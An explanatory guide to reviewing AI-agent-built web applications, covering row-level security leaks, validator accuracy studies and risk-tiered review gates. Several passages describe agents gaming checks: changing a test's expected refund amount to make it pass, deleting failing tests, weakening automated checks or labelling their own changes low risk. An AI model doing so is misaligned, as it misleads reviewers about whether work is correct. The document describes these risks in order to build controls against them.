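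In May 2025, NIST published an entry about Lovable in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), inadequate row-level security let people without an account read or change data in sites that Lovable had generated. Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide which records each user may read or change. The sites' pages contacted the database directly, so these rules had to provide the access control that a back end might otherwise have provided.

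In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes how he and a colleague found the problem while he was working at Replit, a competitor of Lovable. They ran a program that edited the database requests from the home pages of 1,645 Lovable projects, and it found inadequate rules in 170 of them. The program didn't sign in or look beyond the home pages, so it could have missed others.

Two months later, Palmer retested one site, which turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. The rules now appeared to work for signed-in requests, but when he removed the sign-in details from a request, the database accepted it. He could read users' data and add a record marked "paid" without paying. The last row of the engineer's table would have exposed this, but clicking through a preview wouldn't have, because the page wouldn't normally send such a request.

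Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a Spanish record of the same vulnerability, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and also notes the dispute. But customers can protect that data only if they can discover the fault, and many review their applications by using them.

The social network Moltbook, whose founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it, also worked normally for its visitors. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, researchers browsing the site found a database key in its front-end code within minutes. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has row-level security, but Moltbook's database lacked it. The key gave the researchers access to private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million credentials for AI agents' accounts.

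A product owner using a preview of Moltbook would probably have approved it, but an engineer could have found the fault by sending a request to the database without signing in. The repairs also needed more than one test, because after the site's team blocked strangers from reading the sensitive tables, Wiz could still edit posts and then found more exposed tables. The team closed all the gaps about three hours after the first report.

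Many of the applications in a 2026 survey by RedAccess, an Israeli security company, were much easier to check. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the company found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism, summarising an article in *Wired*, says that 5,000 applications had almost no security and that 40% exposed sensitive data. If that means 40% of the 5,000, about 2,000 applications exposed data, so the number of leaks is uncertain. Axios confirmed several leaks, including one of a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

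The platforms replied that users had chosen the settings. Replit's chief executive said that people can make an application private with one click and that public applications are supposed to be accessible. Wix, which owns Base44, said that the owners of two of the applications had made them public deliberately. A public application isn't necessarily a leak, but RedAccess's researchers said that some of the tools made applications public by default, so an application could be public without its owner having chosen that.

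A reviewer could catch many of these leaks by opening the address in a private browser window without signing in. She should also do this at the production address, since the preview may be behind a team sign-in page that production doesn't have. If she sees a sign-in page, she should try an email address that has no connection with the company, because Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes *Wired* as reporting that some of the applications let visitors in with any email address.

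A preview might also have revealed an access rule that an agent had written backwards. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* describes an education application in which the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found a rule that blocked signed-in users and let anonymous visitors through, exposing more than 18,000 people's records. A reviewer who signed in and used a feature that depended on the rule might have seen the refusal, but would then have needed to ask why and test the same feature signed out. According to SC Media, the application had more than 100,000 views, which suggests that the fault wasn't conspicuous.

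### Faults that need traffic, time or another change

Some defects unrelated to permissions also stay hidden when one person uses a preview for half an hour. The refund routine checks that the invoice has no refund, then asks the provider to send the money, and records the refund when the provider replies. If the reply takes half a second, another request that arrives during that time also finds no refund, and the client gets the money twice. The product owner can't trigger this by double-clicking, because the page disables the button after the first click. It can happen when the account holder has the invoice open on two devices, or when a poor connection makes a program resend the request.

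The engineer can test for duplicate refunds by sending 20 refund requests for one invoice at once and checking that the provider's record shows only one refund. To fix the defect, the agent can have the database reserve the refund before the routine contacts the provider, and reject any second reservation. The test can pass even if the defect remains, because the requests may happen to arrive in a harmless order.

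Slow code can also look fast in a preview. Suppose the invoice list makes one database query for the invoices and another for each invoice's refund status, and each query takes five milliseconds. The florist's five sample invoices need six queries, which take 0.03 seconds. A customer with 3,000 invoices needs 3,001 queries and waits 15 seconds. The reviewer would need thousands of sample invoices to notice the delay, although an engineer might recognise the pattern in the diff.

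Data can go wrong too gradually for anyone to notice in a short session. Suppose the application subtracts each refund from the month's takings when the payment provider confirms it, and the provider occasionally sends the same confirmation twice. A repeated confirmation of an £80 refund would take another £80 off the total. The total is correct in the preview, where each confirmation arrives once, but in production the error grows for months. By the time an accountant notices, the company's backups also contain wrong totals. A nightly program that recalculates the takings from individual payments and refunds would reveal the first discrepancy the next morning.

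Code that is hard to maintain may still work correctly at first. The agent could repair the missing ownership check by copying it into every routine that handles invoices, and all ten of the engineer's tests would pass. But if the company later lets accountants see several businesses' invoices, someone has to change every copy, and any copy they miss becomes a vulnerability. The 110 cases of incomplete change propagation that Deng and colleagues found show that agents do miss places that need changing. The engineer therefore asks the agent to put the checks in one place that every invoice request must pass through. The agent does this in the next commit, and the invoice page looks the same as before.

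## Automated checks that run against the same preview

The agent's latest commit changed code that every invoice request passes through, so the product owner can't assume that the features she tested earlier still work. Repeating her review would take another half hour, and she would have to do it again after the next commit. Automated validators, which are programs that test the preview, can take over much of this repetition. The engineer sets up scripted browser tests, a screenshot comparison, two scanners and a browser agent. The browser agent is an AI system that clicks and types on a web page and reports what it observes. He runs them all against the commit URL, so their results apply to the code she is reviewing.

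### Scripted browser tests

A scripted browser test is a fixed list of instructions that a program carries out in a real browser. The engineer's script for refunds opens the commit URL, signs in as the florist, opens an £80 invoice, presses the control labelled "Refund" and confirms. It then checks that the invoice's status reads "Refunded", fetches the list of refunds from the payment provider's test system, and checks that the list contains one for £80.

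The script takes a few seconds and does the same thing every time. If it passed on the last commit and fails on this one, the application has probably changed. Scripts are therefore the best way to retest the older features that the product owner has no time to check.

A script checks only what its author wrote into it, though. If the "Confirm" button turned white on a white background, the script would still find it in the page's code and press it. Harmless changes can also break a script. After the banner changed from "Refund sent" to "Refund requested", any script that waited for the old words would fail even though the code was correct. This problem is worse when an agent builds a whole application. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that labels, page structure and navigation can differ from one run to the next. At the invoicing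 company, the agent changes one feature at a time, so most scripts should keep working.

### Screenshot comparison

A screenshot comparison captures each page on a list in the new preview and compares it pixel by pixel with an approved image. It can catch a change that nobody thought to look for. It would have flagged the misplaced "Save" button in the window for adding a client if that window had been on its list.

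It would also have flagged the refund button, today's date and any text that moved down a line. Someone has to decide which differences the company wanted, and if she approves an image that contains a fault, later comparisons will treat the fault as correct. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds that pixel similarity often doesn't match what people would call similar. It instead uses an AI model to compare each part of a page with the original design, which should tolerate small shifts but makes the score depend on the model's judgement.

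Neither method could have exposed the refund that never reached the payment provider.

### Accessibility and security scanners

An accessibility scanner checks a page's code against a list of rules. For example, each image must have a text description, each input box must have a label, and text must stand out enough from its background. Agent-built pages often break such rules. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 200 community submissions to v0 and related reports on GitHub, and found that poor contrast and missing labels or descriptions were among the most frequent kinds of front-end fault.

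A scanner can check that the refund button has a label, but not that the label is helpful, so "Button 3" would pass. It also checks only what the page is currently showing, so a script has to open the confirmation window before the scanner can check it. The product owner's keyboard test is still useful because a page can pass every rule and still be tedious or confusing to use without a mouse.

Some security scanners read the source code and the list of libraries, and don't need a preview. Others send requests to the running application and check its responses for missing security headers and unsafe cookie settings. They also enter harmless attack text into forms to see whether the application treats it as code. These scanners don't replace the engineer's ten tests with different accounts.

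A scanner without sign-in details reaches only the team's sign-in page and can return a clean report without testing the application. One that signs in and fills out every form may leave the sample data full of clients with nonsense names, so it needs its own preview and database. The engineer should also repeat the header and cookie checks in production, where the hosting settings may differ.

### One refund test by a browser agent

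A browser agent receives its task in ordinary language and looks at the page before choosing each action, so a moved button or reworded banner won't necessarily stop it. Agents differ in how they read the page. Nukrai and colleagues used one that works from screenshots with the controls marked, while Liang and colleagues built one that reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page's text and controls. That description can include a "Confirm" button that has slipped off the bottom of a phone screen, so an agent relying on it might miss the defect.

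Freedom to choose also makes results harder to repeat. He and colleagues report that agents given a loose instruction such as "test the login function" behave unpredictably. In *Vision2Web*, each test therefore states an objective, the actions to take and the conditions for passing. The engineer does the same for the product owner's second criterion:

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The provider's test record shows one £80 refund, however many times anyone presses the button |
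| Starting point | The commit URL, signed in as the florist, with an £80 card-paid invoice that has no refund |
| Actions | Open the invoice in two tabs. Refund it in the first. Without reloading the second, press "Refund" and confirm there too. Reload both |
| Observation | The first tab shows "Refund requested". The second shows "This invoice already has a refund". After the reload, both show "Refunded". The provider's record lists one refund of £80 |
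| Verdict | Pass |
| Saved evidence | The commit's hash and URL, the list of actions, a screenshot after each action, the browser's requests and the server's responses, and the provider's record |

The agent clicks through the application, and a short script fetches the provider's record. Lei and colleagues combine the two methods for a similar reason. A script can verify an exact value but can't judge whether a page looks right, and comparing screenshots reveals little about what happens over several steps. Clicking through the application shows what happens over those steps but is a slow way to check complicated data. Their evaluator is a coding agent that can use a browser and write small tests as it goes.

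It first draws up a checklist, which it is not allowed to change later. It then uses the application, writes a test for each item and scores the results. If a test fails, it examines the application's code and tries again, but it may change only how the test finds a control, not the expected behaviour. Without that restriction, an agent that saw £40 come back on an £80 invoice could make the test pass by changing the expected amount to £40. Lei and colleagues also discard any score that isn't supported by a screenshot, log or test result.

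An automated check should report a broken application differently from a test that never ran. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated web pages, marks a test as skipped if the testing agent can't get the page into the state where the test begins. Its evaluator also logs page changes while the agent acts, which captures brief notifications that a screenshot can miss.

Browser agents are slower than scripts but faster than people. Nukrai and colleagues ran about 1,600 browser tests for each coding model, which took about 20 hours on one machine, or 45 seconds per test. At that rate, checking the product owner's five criteria would take about four minutes.

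### How often browser agents agree with people

Nukrai and colleagues checked the accuracy of their browser agent's verdicts on 300 test runs, drawn at random in equal numbers from tests of new features, of features working together and of older features. Research engineers read each request and test, looked at the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, and gave their own verdict without seeing the agent's. In 39 cases, the screenshots weren't enough, so the engineers opened the application.

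| Human verdict | Agent said fail | Agent said partial | Agent said pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 48 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| Partial | 5 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Pass | 4 | 4 | 204 | 212 |
| Total | 57 | 22 | 221 | 300 |

The verdicts matched in 48 + 11 + 204 = 263 runs, or 87.7%. That rate is inflated because most of the tests passed. A program that always answered "pass" would have matched the humans in 212 runs, or 70.7%. On a scale that corrects for chance, the browser agent scored 0.72 out of 1.

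The humans confirmed 204 of the agent's 221 passes, or 92.3%. They judged ten of the others partly successful and seven failures. A reviewer could therefore usually trust a pass. But this percentage would be higher for applications with fewer defects, even if the agent judged no better.

The miss rate is the share of defective runs that the agent passed. Humans failed 62 runs, and the agent passed seven of them, a miss rate of 11.3%. It marked another seven as partial, so a person checking partial results would still have found those. If partial successes also count as defective, the agent passed 17 of 88, or 19.3%. With only 62 failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. False alarms were rarer. The agent gave a lower verdict to only eight of the 212 runs that humans passed.

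Of the 37 disagreements between the engineers and the agent, 24 came from the 39 runs that the engineers had to inspect live. Agreement was 38.5% on those runs, compared with 95.0% on the 261 that the engineers could judge from screenshots. The 39 runs needed live inspection because their evidence was ambiguous, so the 38.5% doesn't predict how an agent would do on live applications in general. But the gap suggests that a person should open the preview whenever the saved screenshots don't show clearly whether a test passed, whatever the agent's verdict.

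The agent was slightly too generous on tests of features that have to work together. It gave an average score of 0.770, while the humans gave 0.720, counting a pass as 1 and a partial success as 0.5. On tests of new features, the averages were almost the same.

The same application can score much lower when a different model tests it. When Nukrai and colleagues had other models test the same applications, the average Grade, their overall score, fell from 0.579 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.457 with Qwen3.5 397B. The ranking of the coding models remained stable, but the invoicing company can't use that to decide which testing model is right about one refund button.

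Cheaper AI judges can track human scores less closely. Lei and colleagues compared three Claude models with human scores on 200 samples. The most expensive, at $4.66 per task, had correlations between 0.93 and 0.96, while the cheapest, at $1.02, had correlations between 0.76 and 0.81. A high correlation shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that gave every application two points too many would still correlate perfectly with the humans.

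#### Agreement without correctness

A person and a browser agent can agree and both be wrong. If the audit had included the commit with the stand-in refunds, the engineers and the agent would both have passed it based on the screenshots, and the audit would have counted that as agreement.

For 261 of the 300 runs, the humans judged evidence that the agent had collected. The audit is therefore a good test of whether the agent interprets a page correctly, but a weaker test of whether it looked in the right places. Each run received only one human label, so the audit can't be used to measure how often two people would have disagreed. The humans and the agent also answered only the question in each test. If nobody had written a test in which the plumber tries to refund the florist's invoice, they could agree on every run even if the app's access control allowed that refund.

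### Preference, appearance and behaviour

Other validators have similar agreement figures that measure something else. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) scored pairs of applications built from the same request and compared the scores with people's preference votes. The application with the higher score also won the vote in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%, compared with about half expected from guessing. Agreement was 73.8% in the 65 pairs with the closest scores. In the 50 pairs with the widest gaps, the scores and votes disagreed on only one.

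In that pair, one application was a polished game that crashed when the player tried to start, and the other was a plain page with a working Sudoku puzzle. The voter chose the game, but the Sudoku got the higher automated score. Liu and colleagues have to count this against their system because they are measuring preference, but anyone deciding whether to release an application would want the automated verdict. A validator that matched voters' preferences 100% of the time might have learned to approve attractive applications that don't work.

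The gap between how a page looks and how well it works can be even wider. One model tested in *WebRISE*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality on one type of request, but its pages made only 15.5% of the required state changes, such as updating a total after the user removes an item.

The same benchmark tests more directly whether a validator finds defects, using 25 faults inserted into working pages, all in how the pages kept track of their state. A check that tested only whether each action had its expected result caught eight faults under a broad criterion and one under a strict criterion. The *WebRISE* evaluator caught 16. It does better because it has a list of what else should change after an action, including requirements that the user never stated. For a refund, the simpler check might stop when the invoice shows "Refunded", while the fuller one would also check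 the takings and the invoice list. The *WebRISE* evaluator still missed nine of the 25 faults (36%), even though they were the kind it looks for.

*Vision2Web* scores function and appearance separately. A browser agent measures the share of functional checks that the site passes, and an image model rates how closely the pages match the design. The company should also report the two scores separately, because in an average, a high score for the invoice page's appearance could offset a failure to record a refund.

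### Tests that share the code's mistake

A validator can be accurate and still test for the wrong thing. Suppose the coding agent treats refunding an invoice as returning only the last payment. For an £80 invoice paid in two £40 instalments, it writes code that returns £40 and a test that expects £40. The test passes, and a screenshot shows a £40 refund. The code, test and screenshot all follow from the same misreading, so their agreement is not evidence that the refund is correct. The mistake becomes clear when the result is compared with the product owner's fourth criterion, which requires the refund to return both instalments.

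A coding agent's screenshots and recordings show only what it chose to run and keep, which may not include an instalment invoice. The agent may also have made a recording on its own machine, where the stand-in was in use, or just before its final edit. Without a commit hash, a reviewer can't tell which code a recording shows.

The remedy is to set the criteria before the coding agent starts, then have a separate validator apply them to the commit URL. The coding agent may read the criteria, but it must not be able to change them or the validator's instructions. If they are in the same repository as the application, any change to them should require the engineer's approval.

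It is less clear whether the validator should use a different AI model. Nukrai and colleagues found no sign that judges favour their own family of models. Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth among the coding models when it judged itself, and third under two of the other judges. But those judges worked from tests set by someone else, so the result doesn't show whether two copies of one model would misread a vague request in the same way. Using a different model is a sensible precaution if that model is good enough at testing.

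Fixed criteria can leave out a case, so a tester that hasn't seen them also helps. The exploring agent in *WebCraftBench* is told only to act as a software tester, while counters record which lines of the application have run. After three actions in a row that reach no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try. On 360 applications, this raised the median share of functions that ran from 91.9% to 94.3%, and cut the number of applications below 90% from 139 to 99. At the invoicing company, such a record might show that no test has run the instalment code. It couldn't show that the code is right, because a line that returns £40 instead of £80 still counts as having run.

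### TDDev, a system that tests before it accepts

Liang and colleagues built TDDev, a system that implements much of this remedy. Before coding starts, a model turns the user's request into acceptance tests, each with a feature, a list of steps and an expected result. The user reviews these tests. A coding agent then writes the application, TDDev runs it at a local address, and a browser agent performs the tests. For each failure, the coding agent receives a report of the steps completed, where the test failed and what was on the page, then tries to fix the fault.

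The proposed tests are a good start but still need review. Across 101 applications, they covered 575 of the 647 tests that people had written for the same requests, or 88.9%. The gaps included checks for confirmation messages and for whether saved changes persist. The product owner might therefore have to add a check like her first criterion, that an invoice still shows "Refunded" after a reload.

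To check the browser agent, Liang and colleagues wrote ten tiny applications, such as a calculator and a to-do list, and made a broken copy of each. The agent gave the right verdict in all 20 tests of the broken copies but wrongly failed the correct versions in five of 20 tests. In three of those five, it looked for a control by the wrong name, such as "Add" when the calculator's button said "+". In the other two, it failed the application over small differences, such as the wording of a message.

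Catching 20 out of 20 is encouraging, but the defects were obvious ones, such as a missing button or a calculator that subtracted instead of adding. The false alarms also add up across criteria. If each of the product owner's five criteria had an independent 25% chance of failing on correct code, all five would pass only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

The main experiment used 20 applications. In one condition, the coding agent received the acceptance tests but had no tools to run them. In the others, it could test and repair its work in one of three ways: feature by feature, on the whole application at once, or whenever it chose. This table gives the average score on the final tests:

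| Coding model | Model that tested during the work | No testing loop | Feature by feature | Whole application | When the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Sonnet gained between 15.5 and 23.7 percentage points. The agent had the tests in every condition, so the gain came from running them and acting on the results, which means written criteria are much less useful if nobody checks them.

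Qwen3.5's scores rose little or fell when it tested its own work, because it often counted its own clicking errors as faults in the application. It failed 56.2% of its test runs, against 21.3% when Sonnet did the testing, and the coding agent used up its attempts on repairs that the application didn't need. With Sonnet as the tester, all three scores rose above 75.0%, although two of those gains could be due to chance. These results support using a competent tester more than an independent one, since Sonnet did very well when it tested its own work.

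Liang and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5 suggest that false alarms can do harm, because a needless repair can break a working feature. The researchers nevertheless call false alarms "conservative but safe", because they lead only to unnecessary repairs. Useful repairs can also break working features. When another model, MiniMax M3, repaired 20 whole applications over five rounds, the measured score fell between rounds at least once for 14 of them. The researchers sensibly recommend keeping the best version, which may not be the last.

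These gains were measured with the same human-written tests that had guided the repairs, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The final score therefore doesn't show how many other defects the applications contained. TDDev tests a local copy, so to use it for a pull request, the invoicing company would run the same tests again at the commit URL, with the preview's own settings and database.

### What a person should check

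In a small trial, three developers each built an application with TDDev and didn't intervene after revising its tests. With an ordinary tool, they had spent an average of 4.7 minutes per session checking and correcting the work. TDDev saved them that attention, but the trial didn't count the defects they would have noticed in those minutes. Some of the time saved should go into checking the validator.

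The product owner starts with the failed checks. Liu and colleagues point out that a failure can mean that the feature is missing or that the agent running the check couldn't find it, so she opens the commit URL and repeats the recorded actions before anyone asks the coding agent for a repair. She then reviews the uncertain results: partial passes, tests that never ran, and any verdict that the saved screenshots don't clearly support.

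Finally, she repeats a random sample of the checks that passed, using the preview and the provider's record rather than the agent's screenshots. She samples at random because a wrong pass may look as convincing as a right one. A small sample gives limited protection. Rechecking 20 of the 221 passes in Nukrai and colleagues' audit would have had about a 49% chance of including at least one of the seven false ones.

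The browser agent reports that the coding agent's latest commit meets four of the five criteria and fails the one about bank transfers, and it attaches a screenshot of a refund button. The product owner opens the invoice in the screenshot and finds that the client had paid by card, so the browser agent had tested the wrong invoice. She opens one paid by bank transfer and sees no refund button. Then she picks one of the four passed tests at random, the instalment test, and repeats it. The provider's test record shows two refunds of £40.

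## Matching the depth of review to the risk of the change

The refund button now meets all five of the product owner's criteria, but the engineer still has six other pull requests to review. One corrects a spelling mistake on the invoice page, and another changes how the application calculates late fees. If he reviewed them all as thoroughly as the refund button, the spelling correction could wait for days. If he gave each ten minutes, he might approve late fees that are wrong for thousands of clients.

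He can avoid both problems by sorting changes into risk tiers. All changes in a tier must pass the same review gates, which are checks required before anyone can merge or release a change.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

If a company doesn't decide which changes need less review, it may end up reviewing all of them less. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

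| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approving without comment doesn't prove that a reviewer skipped the code, since a careful reader may find nothing wrong. But people with twice the work probably didn't read everything as closely as before.

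The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly over the same period. That is mildly reassuring, but teams revert only the changes they notice are faulty, and a missing ownership check might go unnoticed for months. He et al. conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

The study's main analysis compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. The review figures are only company-wide trends, so they can't show how much of the change in review AI caused. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically, so some of that change was deliberate. The study covered a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and others may have changed less.

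### Three questions and four tiers

The engineer bases his tiers on how much harm a defect could do, whether the company could undo that harm, and whether somebody using the preview would see the defect.

If a defect could do little harm, the change needs only a light review, even if the defect would be hard to see or undo. If it could do more harm but would be easy to see and undo, somebody should use the feature in the preview. If the harm would be hard to undo or the defect hard to see, an engineer should also read the code. Changes need the most thorough review when a defect could do serious harm that is both hard to see and hard to undo.

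This gives the invoicing company four tiers. Each one requires everything in the rows above it, plus its own gates.

| Tier | Examples | Added before merging | Added at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | A spelling correction, a new banner colour | A successful build, a screenshot comparison and a quick look at the preview | Nothing |
| Behaviour in the browser | Sorting the invoice list, a new date picker | Scripted tests of older features, and a short review against written criteria on a laptop and a phone | A check of the error logs |
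| Server logic and stored data | Late fees, the rounding of totals | An engineer reads the diff, tests check exact amounts, and someone checks other pages that show the same data | Gradual release, with the previous build ready to restore |
| Sign-in, permissions, payments, migrations and secrets | The refund button, a new role for accountants | Approval from the engineer responsible for that code, tests with several accounts and with simultaneous requests, a security scan, a trial of any migration on a copy of the production database, and a written rollback plan | Separate approval to release, then a small group of customers first |

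The top tier resembles a rule in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026). Whenever code touches sign-in, payments, secrets or input from strangers, Osmani, a software engineer, wants a security tool to scan it and a person to work out how an attacker could misuse it.

The categories are shortcuts, and the three questions should override them. Changing "Payment due in 30 days" to "Payment due in 3 days" is only a change of wording, but the application would email the mistake to every client, and the company can't recall an email. The engineer should move that change to a category that gets deeper review.

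Another company might need different tiers. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) also considers how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype for themselves can rely mostly on tests, but Osmani warns that people often keep doing this too long after the project gets users.

GitHub suggests a ten-minute schedule for reviewing an agent's pull request. The reviewer spends the first minute or two checking the request's size and file list to decide how deep the review should go, and later spends about three minutes tracing the most important logic through the code. Three minutes might be enough for a change to a date picker, but not for a change to how refunds are issued.

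### Why the refund button belongs in the top tier

The visible parts of the agent's change are a button, a confirmation window and a banner. Judged by appearance, the change belongs in the same risk category as the date picker.

But a defect could pay out other people's money. The company could restore the previous build within minutes, but it couldn't take refunds back from clients' cards. The preview is also a poor guide, because the page looked right both when the payment provider had received no refund and when the florist could refund the plumber's invoices. The change involves payments, permissions and a migration, any one of which would put it in the top tier.

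One of that tier's gates, a test with simultaneous requests, reveals a defect that all the earlier reviews missed. When the engineer runs it, 20 requests for one invoice produce three refunds. The agent has the database reserve each refund first, and on the next commit the same test produces one refund. The company's settings dismiss the approvals of the older commit, so the engineer and the product owner have to approve the new one.

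The tier applies to this change, not permanently to the refund page. If the company later changes only the banner's wording, that pull request belongs in the lowest tier.

### How the repository assigns a tier

The engineer writes a small program that reads each pull request's list of changed files and applies these rules:

- Text and style files go in the wording tier, and other front-end files in the browser tier.
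- Back-end files go in the server tier, and so does any new or updated library.
- Files that handle sign-in, permissions, payments, migrations or secrets go in the top tier.
- Any request for wider access, such as permission to read another database, goes in the top tier.
- Tests, the settings for automated checks, and these rules themselves go in the top tier.
- Files that the rules don't recognise go in the top tier until someone classifies them.

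A pull request takes the highest tier of any file in it.

Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes a similar policy at Ona, a company that sells coding agents. Ona lets an AI agent approve a change only if the change has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch migrations, sign-in or permission rules, infrastructure, monitoring, or the definitions of messages between services. A person still presses the merge button. Payments aren't on the list, so the agent could approve a change to the size of a refund without human review. A company that copies another's list should therefore add whatever could do serious harm in its own application.

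Rules about files can also miss a dangerous edit in an ordinary file. The agent removed the ownership comparison from the invoice query in a general back-end file, which these rules would put in the server tier. An AI model that reads the diff might recognise the edit as a change to permissions. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that labels each change as high or low risk. It labels 92% of security changes as high risk, so it would let about one in twelve through as low risk. Vercel backs up the model with fixed rules that count any change to 100 or more files as high risk and always require a human reviewer for certain files. The invoicing company can let a model raise the tier set by its file rules but never lower it.

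The code-hosting service then has to enforce the gates. The engineer makes the tier program a required check, so nobody can merge a change until the program has run and the change has passed the gates for its tier. He also names code owners, the people who must approve any change to particular files. Merging normally releases a change automatically, so for the top tier he turns that off and requires someone to approve the release separately.

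In a company with one engineer, that engineer is the code owner of everything, so nobody else reads the most dangerous changes. Paying an outside engineer for two hours of review before launching refunds would be worth the money.

An urgent repair may need to bypass the gates. Cloudflare's AI code review system forces an approval if a human reviewer comments "break glass", and records each use. If the invoicing company allows this, someone should do the skipped review the next day.

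### Keeping the agent away from the rules

An agent that can label its own work low risk can easily get it merged with less review. Ona doesn't even let its human engineers classify their own changes, because they would be tempted to choose the lighter review. Osmani recommends that authors state the risk tier in the pull request. This could help a reviewer notice something the rules missed, but it shouldn't decide which gates apply.

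The agent could also weaken the automated checks, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. GitHub advises reviewers to block any merge that weakens these checks until someone justifies the change. Reviewers should look for deleted or skipped tests, lower test coverage requirements, and new conditions that stop a check from running.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed an application together with its deployment files, which can include the scripts that run the tests. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them merged without human inspection. Some owners may have merged their own agents' work, but even among outside contributors without special privileges, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for humans. If people reviewed 60% of such changes from humans, they would review about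 35% of those from agents.

The agent therefore gets an account that can propose changes but can't approve or merge them. The tier program reads its rules from the main branch, so a pull request can't rewrite the rules that apply to it. If the agent proposes an edit to those rules, the edit waits for the engineer's review like any other top-tier change.

### Mixed changes

Agents often tidy up nearby code while they work, so one pull request may contain a refund routine, a spelling correction and a new date picker. A reviewer can't merge half of a pull request, so all of it goes in the top tier, and even the spelling correction has to wait for a migration test.

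Splitting the pull request lets the harmless parts through sooner and leaves the engineer less to read. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, encourages this by using an AI reviewer that won't approve large changes. Stark reports that Ona's engineers also began writing smaller pull requests, because larger ones were more likely to need a human reviewer.

Some changes shouldn't be split. If the agent submitted the refund button and the refund routine separately, the first preview would have a button that did nothing, and the second would have a routine that nobody could reach from the page. The tier program would also classify the button as an ordinary front-end change. Parts that work together should stay in one pull request, or at least share the highest tier that any of them needs.

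### What companies report about grading changes

Cloudflare uses tiers to decide how many AI agents should review a change. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes in 30 days.

| Cloudflare's tier | Which changes | AI agents | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files | 2 | 24,529 | $0.20 |
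| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files | 4 | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any file that looks security-related | 7 or more | 78,611 | $1.68 |

The size of a change indicates reasonably well how much there is to read, but not how much harm the change could do. The agent's style fix that moved the check for an earlier refund could have been under ten lines, and would then have counted as trivial unless the file's name suggested security. Cloudflare also removes lock files, which record the exact versions of an application's libraries, from the diffs it gives its reviewers. This removes a lot of noise, but something else then has to check for vulnerable libraries. Cloudflare sensibly keeps migrations in the diffs, even when a tool has marked them as automatically generated.

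Half the reviews finished in under four minutes, and people used "break glass" on 0.6% of the changes. Cloudflare presents the low figure as a success, and it suggests that the reviewers seldom obstruct developers. But the reviewers are set up to favour approval, and a reviewer that never blocked anything would never need overriding. They reported about 1.2 findings per review, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many were correct or how many defects the reviewers missed. It says that the system can't replace human review. The three simultaneous refunds came from a fault that depends on exact timing, a kind that Cloudflare says is hard to find in a diff.

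*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each change is to cause an incident in production. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest risk scores qualify for automated review. The limit rises to 50% for automated sources with good records. A qualifying change must also pass fixed rules, and an AI reviewer must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Some sources lose their eligibility if they caused even one incident in the previous 60 days.

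RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so its rates would be lower even if its review did nothing. The results are good evidence that a company can separate safer changes from riskier ones, but not that an automated review of the same change is as good as a person's.

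Vercel made a fairer comparison, because both groups contained only changes that its model had labelled low risk. Vercel reverted none of the 671 changes that merged without human review and two of the 513 that a person reviewed. Two reverts are too few to show that either group was safer, and engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so they may have picked the harder ones. The company also reports that one change, correctly labelled high risk, caused an incident after a human reviewer had approved it.

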